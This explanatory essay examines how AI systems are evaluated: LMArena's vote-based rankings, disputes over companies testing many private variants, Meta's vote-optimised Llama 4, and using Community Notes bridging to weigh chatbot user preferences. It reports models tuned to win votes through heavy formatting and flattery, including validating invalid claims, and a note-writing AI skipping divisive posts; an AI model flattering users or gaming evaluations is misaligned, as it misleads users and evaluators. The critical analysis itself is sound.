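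The Community Writer learns from what raters have approved before, much as OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree, so flattering one side won't get it published. But the program can also learn to avoid hard cases. It discards posts when it predicts that no note is likely to pass, including about 83 percent of those in X's largest feed of candidate posts. Most of these posts probably need no correction, but some may contain falsehoods too divisive for raters to agree on. AI writers in general do still write political notes. R Street Institute found that 15.8 percent of these were published, compared with 5.7 percent of people's political notes.

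### How LMArena ranks models

LMArena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project named Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. The scale is similar to that of chess ratings, and a model that scores 100 points higher than another should beat it about 64 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

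The leading models are much closer than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gave the top ten models in early September 2026 scores between 1,492 and 1,507. The first should therefore beat the tenth in only about 52 percent of votes. A model that gains a few points can rise several places without most users noticing a difference.

LMArena hides the models' names, which prevents people from voting for a favourite brand but doesn't make the voters representative. The scores adjust for the strength of a model's opponents, not for who votes, and someone who visits to test logic puzzles may want something different from a teacher or a lonely teenager.

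### Choosing the best of 27 private models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested several private versions and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The paper counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

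The highest of several scores is partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a company entered 27 identical models with that margin, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company can exploit noise if it may choose which score counts. Arena's stronger objection was that the advantage fades. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, falling to zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It also criticised the researchers' simulation, in which they had chosen how much the versions varied. The paper gives inconsistent results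 for that simulation, with an increase of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 from twenty in another.

Arena is probably right that the largest estimates are too high. But 11 points is most of the gap between first and tenth place in the September 2026 ranking, and a company gets the most publicity on launch day, before new votes have corrected the score.

The two sides also disagreed about access. Arena said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some companies knew this. Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that these sales had reached $100 million a year by June 2026.

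### Training models to win votes

Testing many versions also helps a company find one that voters actually prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", but whether it is positive depends on what voters reward.

Meta's Llama 4 entry suggests that companies can aim at those rewards directly. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version to its site. Surge AI reports that when asked the time, the customised model replied with bold text, bullet points and emojis instead of a simple answer.

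Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. It says voters reward long, confident and heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has a reason to criticise unpaid voters. Two people choosing at random would disagree about half the time, so the result could also mean that many of the pairs were hard to rank.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide better evidence about voters' tastes. They found that voters favoured validating answers even to people making invalid claims. Since 2024 Arena has offered rankings that adjust for length and formatting, but this can't correct for flattery in a short, plain answer.

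Companies can also train models on what visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the training would raise a score based on human votes. It does show that a model can get better at one style of test without improving much elsewhere.

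Arena has changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that if a company tested a model privately before release, the model's score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If a score appears before the public release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also lists the models it has retired, which addresses another of the researchers' complaints. But companies may still test several private versions and see the results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

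### Applying the formula to heavy users

An AI company could ask people to rate a model's answers, then use the Community Notes formula to find answers liked by people who usually disagree. Anthropic's 2023 experiment used Polis to do something similar with written statements. A campaign would distort the formula's results less than it would distort a simple count. If thousands of GPT-4o's supporters rated every warm answer highly and every cooler one badly, the formula would place them close together and attribute much of their support to that shared position.

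The program would automatically select which disagreement to bridge. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a version of the model with two scales instead of one, arranged so that the first always captures the largest source of disagreement. On X, that is mostly politics. Among chatbot users, it might be the length of answers, and the program could then miss a smaller split between people who are attached to a model and people who aren't.

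If only heavy users gave ratings, the program would find only the divisions among heavy users. Suppose programmers and novelists who use a model all day disagree about most things, but 80 percent of each group want a change that only 30 percent of other users want. The formula would treat the change as a point of broad agreement, but if heavy users are 5 percent of all users, as in the earlier example, only 32.5 percent of users want it.

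The company could define the groups itself. It knows from its logs how much people use the model, and could ask what they use it for. It would at least need to bridge heavy and light users, people who want a tool and people who want companionship, and speakers of different languages. Any group the company leaves out would have no separate influence on the result.

It would also have to decide how much each group counts. Giving the heavy-user and light-user groups equal weight in this example produces 55 percent support, a majority for a change that two thirds of users don't want. Requiring a majority in both groups avoids that mistake but gives each group a veto, so users who enjoy flattery could block a rule against it.

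A veto does less damage on X, where the post stays as it was if a note fails, but a chatbot has to respond somehow to the request for a tobacco business plan. If the groups can't agree, the company's default stays in place, so the company would keep most of its power over the most disputed questions. The formula would be more useful for finding improvements that nearly everyone accepts, such as being honest about what the model can do.

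Users can broadly agree and still be wrong. If 65 percent of heavy users and 65 percent of light users preferred a flattering answer, that answer would do as well as note B.

The formula is also less informative about people who rarely give ratings. *Two Fault Lines* explains that the penalties pull raters with few ratings more strongly towards zero. The program may therefore estimate the position of someone who has rated thousands of answers quite precisely, but treat someone who has rated three as almost neutral, however strong their views are.

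People who never took part, including those who left because of how the model behaved, have no ratings to weight. If only one former user gives a rating, the company can count it a hundred times, but that treats one person's quirks as the opinions of a hundred people.
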